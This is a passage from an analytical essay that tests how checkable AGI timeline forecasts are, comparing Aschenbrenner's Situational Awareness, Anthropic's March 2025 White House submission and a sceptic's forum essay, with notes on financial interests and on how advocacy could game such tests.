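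Aschenbrenner published his numbers, so anyone can check them. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from each of his two sources comes to four orders of magnitude in four years, a 10,000-fold increase. His best guess was about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, which requires either the higher of his two figures for computing power or nearly five years of growth. This is a modest stretch, and he cites good sources for the growth rates. His weak step is getting from trends in computing power to a specific date for AGI, which he does by an analogy with children's ages. Sarma and colleagues rate those trends as a highly robust signal and specific AGI dates as a weak one. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claims were built on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

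Aschenbrenner gave no probability of AGI by 2027, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* also notes, though he did say that the most likely year should fall later this decade or so. His confidence also varies, since he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in one place and says "we are on course" for it in another. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, he can cite the first phrase and his warning that "the error bars are large", and his critics can cite the second phrase.

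His definition also varies. At one point he defines AGI as AI that can automate basically all jobs people could do remotely. A few paragraphs later, AI only has to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which might happen years earlier. He names several things that could stop progress, above all a shortage of training data, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. To his credit, he says what would push his dates back. Spending can't keep growing this fast after the early 2030s, so if the current expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, "it might be a long way out". He also says he changed his mind once, towards earlier dates.

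Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to separate from his politics. He predicts that the American government will "wake from its slumber" and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He adds that no start-up can handle superintelligence, and that the free world's survival will depend on winning the race. He both expects the national project and thinks the country needs it. The 2027 date makes the project urgent, since someone who thought AGI was thirty years away would have little reason to support it now.

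Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. He launched his investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, though people often describe it as coming later. The website's "About" page discloses that he founded an investment firm focused on AGI and names its first large backers. The introduction to the series mentions his time at OpenAI but not the firm. Fortune (2026) calls the series a launching pad for the fund, which controlled more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

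Few forecasters have backed their views with so much money. The fund had $45 billion in assets at its peak, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). In July 2026 a fall in AI shares forced it to sell its public holdings to Citadel, an investment firm, and its assets fell to about $10 billion. International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026) reports that it gained 439% in the first half of the year and lost 65% in the third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year to September (5.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.89).

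None of those gains and losses depended on whether AGI would arrive by 2027. The fund nearly collapsed while AI models were improving quickly, because it had borrowed to invest and share prices fell. It could also have made a fortune if AGI never arrived, as long as other investors kept believing that AGI was coming. Elon Musk made a related point when he agreed with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence but warned that "the exact timing of investment decisions matters immensely".

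The fund also complicates the search for independent agreement. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) reports that it had bought a stake in Anthropic, which Aschenbrenner has since called "shockingly cheap". He and Anthropic both named 2027, but a reader shouldn't count them as two separate witnesses. His interest now extends to the pace of AI as well. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that comments by Amodei and Altman in September made investors worry about a slowdown in AI development, and every holding that the fund had disclosed for the end of that month later fell in price. (It may have sold them by then.)

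### Anthropic's statement of March 2025

People usually quote a public post in which Anthropic said it expects powerful AI to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post summarises a letter to the White House, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But in the letter Anthropic also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

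Anthropic therefore made three different commitments in one submission. The post will be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by about the spring of 2027. The sentence about the administration allows almost two more years, and the "could" in the letter can hardly be wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* then reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year", although Anthropic had written only about when it would emerge.

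The definition is better than most. Powerful AI has to:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- use every interface available to a person doing digital work;
- work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks;
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

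As of early December 2026, the period named in the post has some months left. Models have come closest on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra has reportedly reached a time horizon of about one working week, though mostly on software. In mathematics, OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof would be worthy of the world's best mathematicians if it holds. But when METR asked recent models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, which is far from Nobel-level work across most disciplines. The prediction looks unlikely to come true on time, but it hasn't failed yet. Anthropic didn't say how to test for Nobel-level ability, so in the spring the company and its critics could look at the same models and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

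Neither version gives a probability, a calculation or a list of things that would change the date. The letter refers to "current research trajectories" and to an essay by Amodei. The post's new evidence that powerful AI will arrive soon begins with two Anthropic products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. The forecast was still in the post on 28 November 2026, but companies seldom rewrite old announcements, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes now.

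Almost everything in the letter leads to a request. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI in every government workflow that involves text, images, audio or video. As a company that sells AI, Anthropic would benefit from the last of these. Other requests were less convenient for it. Anthropic wanted the government to test powerful models for security risks, and said that developers should have to run such tests themselves if there was evidence of critical danger. Many of the requests could also make sense if powerful AI were ten years away, but Anthropic presents them as urgent because it expects powerful AI sooner than that.

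Any benefit to Anthropic came long before anyone could check the date. Later in 2025, the government published an AI plan, and in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission. Anthropic also sold its shares to the public in November 2026, before the period named in the post ended. A failed prediction in 2027 would therefore harm the company much less than if policymakers and investors had waited for the outcome, though this isn't evidence that it wrote the forecast to influence either group.

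### A sceptic's essay

A sceptical essay posted on a discussion forum in October 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. Its author commits to more than Aschenbrenner or Anthropic did, with a definition, a deadline and a number. AGI must equal people in reliability, in adapting to new problems, in creativity and in how few examples it needs to learn something. The last condition is very strict. An AI that did every office job well, but had needed a million examples where a person needs one, would not count. (The author thinks that no such AI could automate all human labour anyway.)

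The author then says they are "upwards of 95%" confident in the figure of 0.1%, which undermines it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and that AGI by 2032 would then have a 10% chance. That possibility adds 0.5%, which brings the total to about 0.6%, six times the stated maximum. Allowing for errors in one's own argument limits how low an honest probability can be, and few arguments about the future of technology are reliable enough to justify 0.1%.

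The essay cites public evidence, including a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, and Epoch AI's estimate that training data will run out around 2028. But it doesn't show how to calculate 0.1% from this evidence. The author says nobody really knows how much computing power it would take to match a brain, which is an important input. The estimates mentioned range from a machine like today's top supercomputers to one that would use between 300 and 300 billion times as much electricity as the United States. One reader pointed out that someone so uncertain about the requirement can't be nearly certain that nobody will meet it.

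The same reader disputed the claim that seven years is too short for a new kind of AI to go from discovery to AGI, noting that large language models went from little more than a research paper or two in 2018 to solving olympiad mathematics seven years later. The author replied that a lot of progress isn't necessarily enough, and that language models still weren't AGI after seven years. This is a fair defence of "probably not by 2032", but justifying a 0.1% estimate requires a reason to think such a breakthrough is almost impossible.

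Some of the essay's predictions can already be checked. The author didn't expect AI agents to improve rapidly. Within four months, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a 12-hour horizon, and later reports put the best models at around a week. An earlier post, apparently by the same author, relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. No model scored above 5% at the time, and the author said high scores would show some progress towards AGI, though even 100% wouldn't show that AGI had arrived. Sarma and colleagues report scores of roughly 85% and 70% for two leading models by February 2026. By the author's own reasoning, these scores should have raised the estimate somewhat.

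Independent forecasters support only part of the conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters also expect AGI well after 2032, but the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. The experts would agree with the essay only if almost all of that 20% fell after 2032, or if the essay's stricter definition of AGI made an enormous difference. The author has no obvious financial interest but does not declare whether one exists. The essay implies a recommendation, since it addresses a community in which many people plan their work around AGI arriving within a few years, and in the comments the author calls planning a whole life around it "extremely imprudent".

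Aschenbrenner and the sceptic also both pick failed predictions from the other side. Aschenbrenner lists ones by LeCun, Marcus and Caplan, and the sceptic lists ones by Amodei, Hinton and developers of self-driving cars. Neither list is much evidence of how often either side is right.

| Test | *Situational Awareness* | Anthropic, March 2025 | Sceptical essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and date | Partly: clear year, two definitions | Partly: detailed definition, three deadlines | Yes, though one condition is extreme |
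| Probabilities | No | No | One figure, too low for the stated doubt |
| Data and assumptions | Mostly: the step from compute to AGI is an analogy | No | Partly: sources but no calculation |
| What moves the answer | Partly: obstacles without odds | No | Partly: some tasks AI should fail |
| Revisions both ways | One, towards earlier | None visible | None visible |
| Interests disclosed | On the website, but not in the introduction | Company named, its gains not spelled out | No interest evident or declared |
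| Disinterested agreement | Little for 2027 | Little for early 2027 | For "not soon", not for 0.1% |
| Cost of being wrong | Large, but tied to share prices | Small | Small |
| Prediction apart from policy | No | No | Mostly |

### Passing polished advocacy, failing an honest hunch

The sceptical essay does better in the table than Anthropic's statement, yet its prediction about AI agents was badly wrong. The tests measure how much of a prediction a reader can check, not whether it is correct. A reader who relies on them can also mistake a forecast for advocacy, or the reverse.

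The first mistake is to pass well-prepared advocacy. For example, a campaign group that wants a law by 2028 might decide that its forecast should put AGI in 2029. It could try different periods of past data, curves and thresholds until a model gives that year, then publish the code, a wide range of dates and a list of its donors. Its sensitivity analysis could vary everything except the threshold. It could move its median two months later one spring and three months earlier the next, and publish its policy paper separately. This group would do better on the tests than all three of the real examples, because nothing it published would reveal the order in which it made its choices.

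This mistake would become more common if the tests were widely used. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem with AI benchmarks, where a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Suppose 80% of sincere forecasts pass the tests but only 40% of advocacy does. Passing doubles the odds that a forecast is sincere. If advocates learn the tests and 70% of their work passes, passing raises the odds by only about a seventh. Disclosures and published code are the easiest parts to imitate. It is harder to fake a record of forecasts that goes back several years, or criticism from outsiders who reran the model and tried to break it.

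The second mistake is to dismiss someone who is sincere and right but offers nothing to check. An experienced researcher may notice that each new model needs less help than the last and say "three years, maybe", with no definition, probability or data. Some researchers can't give their reasons because the evidence is confidential. Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on trends with a remark that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made to Amodei around 2015: "The models, they just want to learn." The remark included no date or checkable event, and Sutskever had good reason to hope it was true. It would have failed nearly every test, yet it described the following decade better than most careful forecasts did. But it is famous because it proved right, and nobody kept a list of the equally confident remarks from 2015 that turned out wrong.
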